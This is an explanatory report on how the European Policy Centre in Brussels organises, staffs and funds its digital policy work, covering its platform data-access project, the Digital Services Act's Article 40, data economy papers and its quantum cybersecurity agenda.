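# Digital policy at the European Policy Centre: staff, structure and evolution

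## How the European Policy Centre organises, staffs and pays for its digital work

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels that studies European Union policies and institutions. It publishes research, advises officials, and brings them together with companies, diplomats and campaigners, often in private. The EPC dates its launch to 1996 and its present legal form, a non-profit under Belgian law, to 2003. It has more than 350 member organisations. In 2024 a team of 52 ran 201 events and issued 132 publications, according to the EPC's *Annual Report 2024*.

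The European Policy Centre (EPC) listed seven research programmes in August 2026, none of them dedicated to digital policy. Most digital work falls to Europe's Political Economy (EPE), the team for economic governance, the single market, and industrial, trade and economic security policy. Health and Societal Resilience (HSR), called Social Europe and Well-being until at least July 2025, handles AI in jobs and healthcare. The other five programmes cover foreign policy and defence (Europe in the World), asylum and labour migration (European Migration and Diversity), elections and enlargement (European Politics and Institutions), climate and environment (Sustainable Prosperity for Europe), and the EPC's links with civil society groups and other think tanks around Europe (Transnationalisation).

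### How digital policy ended up in an economics team

In 2019 digital policy belonged to a different programme, Sustainable Prosperity for Europe, where the policy analyst Johan Bjerkem covered it together with the single market and trade. *An Industry Action Plan* (Bjerkem, Pilati and colleagues, 2019) treated digital technology mainly as a force changing European manufacturing. It called for the EU to move towards "technological sovereignty", arguing that dependence on foreign technology left the EU weaker in negotiations and more open to cyber threats. The cover, dated 7 November 2019, names two programmes, Sustainable Prosperity for Europe and Europe's Political Economy (EPE), so EPE had its present name by then, though it is unclear since when. It is also unclear when EPE took over digital policy, but it had probably done so by early 2021, when one of its analysts, Andreas Aktoudianakis,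 was discussing vaccine certificates on the EPC podcast.

The remit of the European Policy Centre's *Europe's Political Economy* (EPE) programme has continued to change. In spring 2025 its page listed economic governance, the single market, industrial and digital policies, and strategic autonomy (the EU's capacity to act without depending on others). It listed "digital and emerging technologies" as a single priority, with quantum as the example. The programme also followed the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and advertised recent hires in emerging technology and cybersecurity.

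By late November 2026, the European Policy Centre had added energy, trade and economic security to the list of policies on its *Europe's Political Economy* page. The page no longer mentioned strategic autonomy or the Trade and Technology Council. Digital policy was still on the list, but the priority technologies were now clean tech, semiconductor and AI value chains, and quantum. These are mostly things that Europe worries about being able to make or buy, so a reader of this version alone would expect work on chip supply before work on privacy law.

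EPE has been drawn towards economic security, meaning the protection of an economy from coercion, supply cut-offs and dependence on rivals. It began an Economic Security Project in 2023 and opened 2024 with a conference where Georg Riekeles, the head of the programme, and Paweł Świeboda presented a paper arguing that the EU should make the subject central to its agenda for 2024-2029. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, took part. The project grew into the Brussels Economic Security Forum, which holds an annual summit and closed discussions with senior officials and company executives. Riekeles and Świeboda co-direct the Forum. Świeboda, whom the European Policy Centre's *Pawel Swieboda* page describes as a senior visiting fellow, used to run the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience research effort. In May 2026 the European Policy Centre published the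 Forum's work in the *Brussels Economic Security Review* (2026), which includes articles on financial security and critical technologies.

EPE's 2024 events had the same slant. It ran 21 events on its own that year, and six had a digital subject in the title: a data strategy for Europe, semiconductors, the EU's digital targets for 2030, quantum sensing in defence, cybersecurity, and a meeting of the quantum task force. Two of the six titles mention economic security.

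### The analysts, from 2021 to 2026

Andreas Aktoudianakis had a background in political theory. Before the EPC, he was special adviser to the director of the Open Society European Policy Institute, and he had taught at St Andrews and Edinburgh. His EPC profile lists his subjects as the EU digital agenda, new technologies, "industry 4.0" (factories of connected machines) and digital sovereignty (Europe's ability to control, or choose freely among, the digital technologies it relies on).

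Andrea G. Rodríguez was at the EPC by July 2022, when it noted an article she had written on EU digital policy for a Spanish foreign affairs magazine. Her title was Lead Digital Policy Analyst. According to the EPC's *Andrea García Rodríguez* profile, she came from CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona, where she had led research at an observatory of AI in cities. She had a master's degree in security, intelligence and strategic studies, and had advised NATO as one of a group of 14 young leaders. She was still at the EPC in autumn 2023, when she recorded a podcast on quantum cyberattacks. None of the EPC's 2024 publications carries her name, so she had probably left by early that year. CEPS's *Andrea G. Rodríguez* page now lists her as an associate research fellow at CEPS, another Brussels think tank, and as the head of a quantum technology consortium in Delft.

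Giulia Torchio, who was much earlier in her career, then took over the lead. She had recently finished a master's degree in Amsterdam, with a thesis on what Web 3.0 technologies (decentralised successors to today's web) mean for the people whose data they process, and had spent a summer at the US Federal Trade Commission. The European Policy Centre's *Giulia Torchio* profile lists digital policy, "internet paradigms", AI and transatlantic relations. In 2024 she led EPE's work on three large files: the AI Act (the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk), the 2030 digital targets, and the geopolitics of data. She also worked with the social programme, enough that the annual report places her there on one page and in EPE on another.

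Francesco Tasin joined her as a programme assistant. He had studied psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford, and then AI governance on a summer fellowship from Talos, an organisation that prepares people for work on European AI policy. His European Policy Centre profile is almost entirely about AI, including its social and economic effects, ethics and international governance. He and Torchio co-wrote a piece in February 2025. By July he was no longer on the staff list.

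Varg Folkman approaches digital policy through industry and competition. He practised law in Norway and reported on competition and industrial policy for Politico Europe before joining EPE as a policy analyst. His EPC publications date back to at least April 2024. The European Policy Centre's *Varg Folkman* profile lists digital infrastructure alongside state aid, trade and relations with China, and one of his projects covers subsea cables. He also edits the Forum's review.

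Riekeles has run the programme since at least 2024, when detailed records of its staff begin. His listed subjects include digital policy, negotiations, trade, defence and the single market. *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, which he wrote with Ryan, argues that the EU should enforce its data protection law against the large American firms rather than change the law.

Samuel Goodger, who works outside EPE, came to the EPC as a Talos AI Fellow and was commenting in the press as an EPC analyst by May 2025. In July 2025 his title was AI Policy Fellow in the social programme. He has since become a policy analyst in the same programme, which has been renamed. His dissertation at the London School of Economics looked at how generative AI might change the demand for skills in Italy, and his EPC profile lists AI, labour, healthcare and education. Paul Timmers, Senior Adviser on Digital Transformation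 and Cybersecurity, is one of the outside experts the EPC calls on when needed.

### Who covers it now

In spring 2025 EPE had seven posts, two of them largely devoted to AI and digital policy. In late November 2026 it listed three: an associate director, a senior policy analyst and a policy analyst.

Riekeles holds the first post. The senior analyst is almost certainly Philipp Lausberg, who works on economic governance and industrial policy and whom Politico quoted under that title in July 2026. The policy analyst is probably Folkman, who was in the programme in August 2026, but could be Svitlana Taran, who led EPE's sanctions project with Lausberg in 2024. None of the three works mainly on digital regulation.

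Torchio was still there in the run-up to the EPC's 2025 Annual Conference, when *The perils of techno-optimism and the case for regulation* listed her as EPE's policy analyst and Myriam Iehl as its programme assistant. No post like Torchio's remains, so she has probably left, but no date is available. The three posts may not be the whole team, since none is for a programme assistant and Iehl co-wrote an EPC round-up in September 2026.

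In late November 2026, the European Policy Centre's *The EPC team* page included a "Senior Fellow for Technology Policy", but it is unclear who holds the post. It does not seem to be Chris Kremidas-Courtney, the EPC's most prolific writer on AI in the newspapers, who is a senior adviser in Europe in the World according to the EPC's *Chris Kremidas-Courtney* profile. The post was not among the outside experts on the EPC's *The EPC team* list of July 2026, so it is either a staff position or a new one. That list did include two digital advisers. One post matches Timmers's title, and Fabio Colasanti held the other, for the "Digital Agenda", in October 2024, according to the EPC's *External experts* list.

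In practice, a journalist or official with a question about platforms and data law would go to Riekeles, one with a question about cables and other infrastructure to Folkman, and one with a question about AI at work or in hospitals to Goodger. The EPC has had a recognisable digital lead for most of its recent history, but whether it has one now depends on the unidentified fellow.

### Publications, podcasts and task forces

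The EPC's main series, from longest to shortest, are Discussion Papers, which are full pieces of research, Policy Briefs, which aim at recommendations, and Commentaries, which give opinions on current events. The EPC also produces Flash Analyses (quick takes on a single event), op-eds for outside newspapers, and compendia of short pieces by many authors.

The annual report ends with a list of the year's publications, which has 136 entries. Four titles appear twice, leaving the 132 publications that the EPC reports. In the table, a title counts as digital if it names a digital technology, the companies that sell it, or a rule for either.

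| Series | Titles in 2024 | Digital titles |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | 42 | 1 |
| Discussion Paper | 30 | 4 |
| Flash Analysis | 21 | 3 |
| Policy Brief | 12 | 1 |
| Op-ed | 9 | 2 |
| All others | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 11 |

The 11 digital titles make up about 8% of the 132. Including two more that mention "technology" without specifying the kind raises the share to about 10%. Counting by title is crude, since a paper on economic security can discuss chips for pages without mentioning them in its title. Even so, digital policy was a small part of what the EPC published in the year the EU adopted the AI Act.

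Torchio wrote or co-wrote five of that year's eleven digital titles, and Folkman two. The other four came from outside EPE: two on digital tools for farming and for citizens' part in the green transition, one by Kremidas-Courtney on quantum technology, and one by a research fellow on the United Nations and AI. If Torchio has left, the EPC has lost the person who worked on nearly half of those titles.

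The podcast covers the analysts' current work. An episode on access to platform data came out of the Governing Platforms project with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Rodríguez's guest for the episode on quantum cyberattacks was Jesse Robbers, a director of Quantum Delta NL, a Dutch foundation and EPC member.

The more distinctive format is the task force, in which the EPC gathers companies, officials and researchers for a series of meetings, many of them closed, and then publishes recommendations. The task force behind the 2019 industrial policy paper, for example, started in 2017 and held workshops and public events in Brussels and several countries outside Belgium, with speakers such as Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner. The EPC presented its views on industry at two meetings of EU ministers in 2018, well before the final paper came out. The European Climate Foundation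 and the European lobbies of the chemical and pharmaceutical industries funded the work. Bjerkem and colleagues thank all three in the paper and add that support for the EPC does not amount to endorsement of the contents.

That arrangement usefully allows the people who would have to live with the recommendations to discuss them, but it has the drawback that industries with a stake in the outcome paid for the discussion.

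### Income, members and the question of influence

The EPC took in €5,737,164 in 2024 and finished with a surplus of €228,373. About 60% of the income, €3,461,237, was programme support, money organisations gave towards particular events and publications. Membership fees brought in 18%, or just over €1 million. Most of the rest came from two foundations, King Baudouin (€399,000) and Stiftung Mercator (€406,584), and from an EU operating grant of €290,000.

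Total income grew by 37% from €4.19 million the year before, and project money accounts for all of that growth. Programme and other income rose from €1.82 million to €3.48 million, while grants and donations fell and membership fees rose slightly. In a single year, the EPC came to depend on sponsored projects for well over half of its budget.

Technology companies are prominent among the members. The nine platinum members, the top tier, include Amazon, Apple, Google and PhotonDelta, a Dutch foundation for photonic chips. Facebook, Huawei, TikTok and the chip equipment maker ASML are corporate members. The annual report gives a total for membership fees but no figure for what these companies paid. The Governing Board, which sets the EPC's strategic direction, includes the chief executive of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

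Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in *The Lobby Network* (2021) that the large technology companies had too much access to EU policymakers and that think tanks helped to spread their message. The EPC appears in LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, an alphabetical list of organisations in the network of the twenty leading companies. Its inclusion is evidence of a tie, but not of the tie's effect.

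The EPC publishes its members by tier and project contributions above €3,000, so it is a poor fit for a further complaint in Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field*, that funding links of this kind often stay hidden. The smallest entry in its *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* is €3,114 from the Talos Network, the organisation behind the fellowships that Tasin and Goodger held. The EPC also says it joined the EU's register of lobbyists in January 2009, before any other major Brussels think tank on EU affairs.

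The EPC says that "none of the financing it receives affects its independence in any way". No think tank could prove this, and the EPC's accounts don't. The best evidence for it is what the staff write. Riekeles's *I Saw Firsthand How US Tech Giants Seduced the EU* (2022), published in the Guardian, attacked the companies' lobbying, and the EPC has since repeated the warning in its own publications, including *European sovereignty and the empire of technology*. A programme head who does that while Amazon, Apple and Google are paying members is not obviously under their influence.

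Funding may affect the choice of subjects as well as the conclusions. An organisation that depends mostly on project money will find it easier to work on subjects somebody will pay for, and companies have more to spend on this than patients or tenants do. Members also get a seat in small meetings with officials. Neither effect would be visible in the text of a paper, and disclosing the funding would not remove them.

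### Smart Worlds, a sponsored project

Smart Worlds, a project on connected devices in healthcare, belonged to both EPE and what was then the Social Europe and Well-being programme. The Vodafone Institute for Society and Communications, a platinum member of the EPC, supported the project. Vodafone, the telecoms group, sells the connections that such devices need.

The project ran through 2024 in the usual sequence. At the roundtables, a representative of Europe's doctors, a European Commission official and a researcher from another think tank joined the EPC's analysts to weigh the benefits of connected devices and AI-guided treatment against unequal access, cyberattacks and the misuse of data. They supported a Europe-wide observatory for digital equity and shared guidelines on data governance. In July, Danielle Brady, of the social programme, and Torchio published a Discussion Paper, *Healing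 Bytes*. The same three guests took part in the policy dialogue on the finished research, where participants again discussed privacy, oversight and the ability of devices to work together.

None of the speakers the EPC names came from Vodafone, and the risks were properly discussed. But the recommendations are mild: an observatory and guidelines would cost a seller of connected devices very little. The premise that hospitals and homes will fill up with such devices also suits the sponsor well, though it may still be right. The annual report gives no figure for what the institute paid.

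## Work on online platforms and the data economy

### The Governing Platforms project

For about a year, until October 2020, the EPC worked with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, on how the EU should regulate online platforms. The EU and its member states were then trying to make Facebook, Google, Twitter and YouTube police what users posted or show users a fair variety of sources. AlgorithmWatch expressed doubt in its launch notice, *New project*, that these strategies would strengthen public debate.

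AlgorithmWatch coordinated the Governing Platforms project. The European Policy Centre's *Governing platforms project* page lists the EPC and the Mainzer Medieninstitut, a media law institute, as its partners, and Civitates, a philanthropic initiative, as the funder. Unlike the 2019 task force on industry, the project received no company money. The EPC lists it under Janis Emmanouilidis of the European Politics and Institutions programme, though Aktoudianakis of EPE spoke for it in public. The project fits the European Politics and Institutions programme because it was more about democracy than about markets.

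The partners commissioned three studies from Mainz and the University of Amsterdam, covering whether algorithms threaten democracy, the legal options, and how other industries give researchers access to data. Participants from around Europe discussed the issues in a series of meetings, and AlgorithmWatch collected stories from researchers whom platforms had refused. The recommendations were published on 29 October 2020, signed by 27 organisations, including the two organisers, and 19 academics. No platforms signed, but Reporters Without Borders, Access Now and the Open Society European Policy Institute, where Aktoudianakis used to work, did.

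The next day Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, gave the keynote at the launch, according to the European Policy Centre's *Beyond the buzzwords* (2020) page. The coalition clearly had access to the Commission's leadership, but the Commission published its proposal less than seven weeks later and had probably written most of it by the time of the launch.

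### Why outsiders wanted the data

AlgorithmWatch's recommendations, *Putting Meaningful Transparency at the Heart of the Digital Services Act*, start from a dispute with Instagram. In spring 2020 AlgorithmWatch found signs that Instagram's algorithm showed semi-nude photos more prominently in followers' feeds, and so pushed women who post there to show more skin. Facebook, Instagram's owner, replied that the group misunderstood how Instagram worked. AlgorithmWatch couldn't prove its claim, and Facebook, which didn't have to disprove it, refused to release data that might have settled the matter.

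Platforms are hard to scrutinise because each user sees a different feed. A platform can tell users why a particular post appeared, which is useful to them, but this doesn't show the combined effect of millions of feeds. Finding out whether a platform spreads disinformation, or enforces its own rules evenly, requires data on many users at once, which usually only the company has.

Researchers' existing ways of getting this data were getting worse. Platforms had cut back their public APIs, which let outside software request data. Some researchers had private agreements with a platform instead, but they feared losing access if they annoyed it. The data platforms released was often inaccurate or not machine-readable. Research also concentrated on the most open platforms, so the evidence about "social media" was disproportionately about those platforms.

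AlgorithmWatch and its partners wanted three changes, including a binding duty on dominant platforms to disclose data, with rules on who could see what and who would check it. They wanted the rules to be based on technical features, such as advertising, search, ranking and content moderation, because terms like "disinformation" and "hate speech" are vaguer and politically charged.

The second was an EU institution to run the system. It would rule on platforms' confidentiality claims, audit the accuracy of their disclosures, and help journalists, academics and campaigners use the data. The third was compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Detailed data would stay in a closed virtual environment under the institution's control. The model was Findata, the Finnish body that gives researchers access to health records.

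The case for a legal duty to disclose is strong, since voluntary disclosure lets a company withhold the data that would embarrass it. The proposed institution is less convincing. The coalition wanted it to be only a "transparency facilitator", to keep politics out, but also to enforce the rules, settle disputes, audit companies and host sensitive data. Those powers would make it a regulator, and platforms would oppose it as they would any regulator. The proposal also included no cost estimate.

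### How Article 40 compares

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For data that the public can't see, a researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each member state appoints. If the coordinator approves, the platform must provide the data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results available for free. A lighter route, without vetting by a regulator, covers data already visible on the platform and is also open to researchers at non-profit groups.

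The binding duty and the focus on the largest platforms match what the coalition wanted. Much of the rest doesn't:

| | Coalition, October 2020 | Article 40 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | A single EU institution | The coordinator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland |
| Who holds the data | The institution, for detailed data | No central body; the platform provides access |
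| What the data is for | Public-interest scrutiny, organised by technical feature | Research on "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections |
| Journalists | Included | No route of their own |

The third row matters because Article 40 requires a researcher to connect a request to a risk before seeing the data that would show whether the risk is real. But the list of risks is broad, so a well-drafted application should usually meet this requirement.

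There is no good evidence that the project produced the law. AlgorithmWatch itself reported that the European Parliament had passed three resolutions calling for more transparency the week before. Aktoudianakis said at the time that the EPC would follow the legislation and press for the recommendations. The Commission's first draft limited access to non-public data to university academics, and the final text widened it, as the coalition would have wanted. But many other groups were lobbying for the same change.

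The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024, as Jaursch (2024) noted in *The Digital Services Act is in effect*. However, researchers could not request non-public data under Article 40 until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. They now apply through a central online portal, and 2026 is the first full year of the vetting system.

The main difficulty with public data has been getting platforms to comply. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The title of the DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective* suggests that campaign groups have had difficulties too. On the act's third anniversary, AlgorithmWatch said in *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* that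 the law still needed work to serve users and that EU technology rules were under attack from the Trump administration.

### Aktoudianakis's three papers of 2020

Aktoudianakis's own papers covered a wider range of topics than the project and dealt more with competition. The first, *Data adequacy post-Brexit* (Aktoudianakis, 2020), was published on 17 June 2020 as a chapter in an EPC book on relations with Britain after Brexit. He argued for keeping data moving between the EU and the UK, both to support the recovery from Covid-19 and to serve the two sides' longer-term interests. The legal question was whether the Commission would issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. He set out three scenarios leading towards a decision.

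Aktoudianakis (2020) published the second, a Policy Brief titled *Getting the Digital Services Act right*, on 23 July, while Governing Platforms was still running. He proposed incentives for platforms to be both competitive and transparent, a central EU agency to enforce the act, and stronger national data protection authorities to safeguard researchers' access. He had therefore called for a central EU body and access for independent scrutiny three months before the coalition published. It is hard to tell whether he brought these ideas to the project or took them from it.

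The third and longest paper, *Fostering Europe's Strategic Autonomy* (Aktoudianakis, 2020), was published on 18 December as part of a joint project with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It grouped its proposals under three verbs: "brace" (reduce dependence on foreign technology), "empower" (build a stronger digital market at home) and "engage" (use EU regulation to influence rules elsewhere).

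He did not formally define the "data economy", but the term refers to the value that businesses, governments and researchers get from generating, processing, sharing and reusing data. It extends beyond the technology industry to include, for example, a farm or factory that learns from its own machines. He wanted far more data sharing, including from companies to governments, and complained that only 12% of small and medium-sized firms used big data.

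The figures he quoted for the size of the data economy are shaky. One, from Breton, was more than €730 billion in 2020, or 4% of GDP. Another estimate was that it would grow from 2.4% of GDP in 2018 to 5.8% by 2025. The European Policy Centre's *Data Strategy 2.0* page gives the Commission's figure for 2018 as €301 billion. If the two euro amounts measured the same thing, the data economy would have more than doubled in two years. They probably don't, so I would say only that the data economy was worth hundreds of billions of euros.

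Aktoudianakis's main example of dependence was cloud computing. Amazon had 45% of the world market and Microsoft 17.9%, and by one estimate 92% of the data produced in the West was in the United States and 4% in Europe. He pointed out that moving the servers would not be enough, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities obtain data that American firms hold in any country. He also called the act one of the main reasons the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement on transatlantic data transfers, in July 2020. This looks like a mistake, because the judgment was based on American surveillance law, chiefly Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

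He placed his hopes in Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan for a European cloud infrastructure. Foreign companies could offer services through it but couldn't sit on its strategic board without a European headquarters. This restriction would give Europeans control over the rules but do little about the CLOUD Act wherever an American firm still held the data. Gaia-X became mainly a body for common standards, not the alternative to American providers that he had expected by early 2021.

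Aktoudianakis worried about "data power", the advantage a company gains by combining data from several services. Amazon, for example, could use data on the shops it hosts to compete with them. He supported the Digital Markets Act's advance rules for the largest firms, and regretted that the Commission had dropped a separate tool for investigating markets. He also wanted an open data-access framework, so that smaller companies could get data from dominant ones and a wider range of researchers could study online harms.

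Access for researchers and access for competitors need different safeguards. A researcher can work inside a closed system and publish only the results, whereas a competitor wants to take the data away and build something with it. Aktoudianakis suggested that "data altruism", in which people consent to the reuse of their data for the public good, could support the framework. Data volunteered this way would be a poor basis for studying platforms, because volunteers may be quite unlike other users.

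His position on privacy law was also awkward. He thought that reforming the GDPR would send the wrong signal abroad, but later in the same paper he wanted the EU to adapt it at its 2024 review, with a clearer distinction between personal and non-personal data. He also proposed special access regimes for small firms working on AI and more money for the authorities that enforce the law. His case for enforcement is stronger. He cited large differences in resources between national authorities, and Riekeles and Ryan later made enforcement central to their own argument.

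### Was geopolitics already there?

The EPC's digital work already covered geopolitics as well as data in 2020. Aktoudianakis began his December paper with the balance of power in global affairs and ended it by warning about Europe's declining weight in the world. He also discussed Chinese cyberattacks on hospitals, dependence on foreign chips and the risk of a "G2 world" run by the United States and China. He wanted the EU to appoint a technology envoy and to consider regulating military AI. Bjerkem and colleagues at the EPC had called for technological sovereignty a year earlier.

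His recommendations were fairly restrained, however. He opposed banning Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from Europe's 5G networks, although he thought relying on any single supplier was dangerous. Huawei had spent about $14.8 billion on research and development in 2018, against roughly $5 billion at Nokia and $4 billion at Ericsson. He argued that a ban would take competitive pressure off the two European firms and could set back work on 6G. He also warned that digital sovereignty should not mean independence or protectionism, though he was willing to consider looser limits on state support for European companies.

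I think he underrated security. Competition is a good reason to want several suppliers, but it doesn't show that a particular one is safe to have inside a hospital's or power station's network. Still, he had clearly considered the geopolitics and favoured openness.

The data work also continued in 2023, when the EPC ran Data Strategy 2.0 with Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Data Act. Its roundtables covered shared European data spaces, the right to move data between services, and technology that helps companies comply with regulation. None of EPE's six digital events in 2024 was about the democratic scrutiny of platforms, and that work seems to have faded. The EPC returned to digital sovereignty in a 2025 paper, written during Donald Trump's second presidency.

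Rodríguez's first recorded outputs, from the summer of 2022, fall between these points. The European Policy Centre lists four in under six weeks:

- On 6 June she took part in a session of a House of Lords committee on digital fraud.
- On 21 June she spoke on a panel called "Global effects of Europe's digital sovereignty attempts" at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance.
- On 1 July the Spanish foreign affairs magazine *Política Exterior* published her article "Una política digital dual para la UE" ("A dual digital policy for the EU").
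- On 12 July she moderated a panel on technology diplomacy at a summer school in Barcelona.

Three of the four had an international subject or a foreign-policy audience. Aktoudianakis had already worked on sovereignty, but he had mostly asked what Europe needed for itself, while the EuroDIG panel was about sovereignty's effects on the rest of the world. The titles suggest that digital policy at the EPC was moving closer to diplomacy by mid-2022. Titles alone are limited evidence, however, and a new analyst's early invitations may reflect her contacts as much as the EPC's plans.

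## Work on quantum technology and cybersecurity

### The quantum task force

At the EPC, Rodríguez mainly researched how quantum computers will affect encryption. She did this for Europe's Quantum Frontier, a task force that the EPC has run since 2022 with the Dutch foundation Quantum Delta NL. The foundation is the task force's founding partner and also supports the work.

The European Policy Centre's *Europe's Quantum Frontier* page describes the group's core members as experts from "selected think tanks" who know quantum technology or a related policy field. Researchers and engineers join them for particular topics. The page gives no names. The group meets four times over a year, each time on a different subject, with a short briefing note.

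The acknowledgements in a March 2023 paper are the best evidence of who took part. They list twelve people who gave comments, including Neil Abroug, who coordinated France's quantum strategy, Thierry Botter of the European Quantum Industry Consortium, and two people from Quantum Delta NL. Some of the twelve may have attended a single workshop.

The European Policy Centre first planned to cover supply chains, cybersecurity, the quantum knowledge economy and ethics. Its current list of subjects keeps the first two but replaces the others with civilian and military sensors and "end-user applications".

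Before turning to security, the task force worked on value chains, from materials and components to the finished machine. Riekeles (2023) found in *Quantum technologies and value chains* that a few countries controlled critical parts of a quantum computer, and that these parts had few substitutes. Europe had plenty of research and, by his count, nearly €7 billion in public money, second only to China. But its industry consisted mostly of start-ups, while IBM, Google, Intel and Amazon dominated in the United States. Several of the start-ups would soon need €25-150 million each to grow, and European investors were not offering it.

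His ten recommendations included regular mapping of the supply chain, a public-private industrial alliance, EU funds that buy shares in growing companies, and a path to a European foundry for quantum chips. He advised caution with export controls, because young companies need foreign customers and suppliers.

### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, even though anyone may be listening. They then protect the traffic with a faster, symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the data.

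Public-key systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some trial and error. RSA, one of the most common systems, uses far larger primes. In RSA-2048, their product has 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor it in a useful time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find the prime factors of very large numbers, which would break RSA encryption. His method would also break Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve signatures, which depend on a related problem. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable, and longer keys largely protect them.

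In a harvest attack, an attacker copies encrypted traffic, including the exchange that set up the key, and stores it until someone builds a quantum computer that can recover the key. Rodríguez (2023), in *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe*, used state secrets as an example. Belgium declassifies documents after 20, 30 or 50 years, depending on how secret they are, and she thought an adversary might be able to read some of them within seven years.

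Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable mathematical problems with others that no known quantum method solves efficiently. Many involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that the new problems are hard. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers. NIST, the US standards agency, began its selection process in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. Switching to the new algorithms protects future traffic but not traffic that somebody has already copied.

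### When to start

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo whose forecasts Rodríguez cites, has a rule for timing the migration. He adds the number of years that data must stay secret to the number of years that the migration will take. If the total exceeds the years until a capable quantum computer arrives, some data will become readable too early.

Suppose that an organisation's data must stay secret for 15 years, its migration takes 8, and the machine arrives in 12. The total is 23, which is 11 more than 12. If the migration starts today and the old encryption protects everything until it ends, the exposure looks like this:

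| When the organisation sends the data | When secrecy may end | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | Year 12 | 0 |
| Today | Year 15 | 3 |
| Just before the migration ends, in year 8 | Year 23 | 11 |

To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have had to start migrating eleven years ago and finish three years ago. Starting today is still worthwhile, because each year of delay adds another year of vulnerable traffic. It makes sense to begin with the data that must stay secret longest, because in this example data that must stay secret for four years or less is safe even if it moves last.

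The deadline for migrating digital signatures is less strict, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. A migration that ends in year 8 therefore leaves four years to spare.

The arrival date is the least reliable number in the calculation. Rodríguez's 2023 paper gave a 1 in 7 chance that quantum computers would break the most common systems by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2031, using figures from a 2016 paper by Mosca. No such machine is publicly known, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast. Her second paper mentions 2030 in one place and 2027 in another, citing the same 2016 paper for 2027. But the case for starting early holds even if these dates are wrong by many years, because with the other numbers in the calculation, the organisation would be safe only if the machine were at least 23 years away.

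### The 2023 paper

Rodríguez complained that the EU had put its effort into the wrong technology for the immediate problem. The EU's flagship project was EuroQCI, a planned secure network that all 27 member states had joined. It relies on quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a shared key by exchanging particles of light. An eavesdropper disturbs the particles, so the parties can detect the intrusion.

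Key distribution needs special hardware, though, and a separate way to check who is at the other end. Its range was about 200 km. Longer links need relay stations that turn the quantum signal into ordinary data and back, and an attacker inside a station could read the key. Rodríguez doubted that EuroQCI would meet its 2027 target. Even a finished network would mainly serve governments and critical infrastructure, leaving their suppliers exposed.

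Meanwhile, the United States had passed a law, adopted a national strategy and told federal agencies to list their vulnerable systems. Europe had little policy of this kind, despite having much of the expertise. Thirteen of the 19 researchers behind the four algorithms NIST had selected by 2022 worked at European institutions.

The European Policy Centre lists her six recommendations in this order:

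1. Establish an EU Coordinated Action Plan on the transition. In the full paper, this has goals, deadlines and monitoring of national plans.
2. Set up a group of national experts within ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to share good practice and identify obstacles.
3. Help to set priorities, and promote cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly when someone finds a flaw.
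4. Coordinate politically between the Commission, member states and security agencies on which technologies to use and where.
5. Coordinate technical research on the gaps in quantum-safe technology, such as long-distance links for key distribution.
6. Explore sandboxes, controlled settings for trying out near-term applications.

The first three are the most useful because they deal with harvest attacks directly. Agility was a particularly good idea, as researchers had already found flaws in candidate algorithms. The paper is less convincing on cost. It describes the switch to post-quantum cryptography as "little more than a software update", but also calls for inventories of every vulnerable system and new tools to find them. Old equipment that cannot take the update would also need replacing.

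### The 2025 paper

Rodríguez had left the EPC by the time it published her sequel, *A quantum cybersecurity agenda for Europe II* (Rodríguez, 2025), in January 2025. The sequel shifted the focus from whether the EU needed a plan to who should go first and who should pay.

She started with supply chains, where an attacker can reach a well-defended organisation through a weaker supplier. Her main example was the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. The campaign began in September 2019 and nobody detected it until December 2020.

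The example supports her point about suppliers better than her point about quantum computers. She suggests that attackers with quantum computers could crack passwords more easily, and refers to the 2021 attack on the Colonial oil pipeline, but those attackers used an exposed password and didn't need to crack it. Forged signatures are a stronger reason to worry, because attackers could use a quantum computer to make a malicious update look as if it came from the real supplier.

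Rodríguez wanted the EU to decide who must switch first by using the list of sectors in NIS 2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive. The directive covers more sectors than its 2016 predecessor, including cloud services, space and public administration, and requires organisations to manage risks from their suppliers. Using its list would avoid years of arguing over a new one and let existing authorities oversee the duty to switch. She also proposed an EU-wide database of vulnerable infrastructure, which would help with planning but would also be an attractive target for hackers.

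On money, she wanted existing programmes to pay:

- InvestEU, which backs investments with an EU budget guarantee of €26.2 billion. Its €8 billion security initiative could support quantum networks.
- The Digital Europe Programme, with €1.6 billion for cybersecurity.
- The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which would distribute funds to companies and public bodies.

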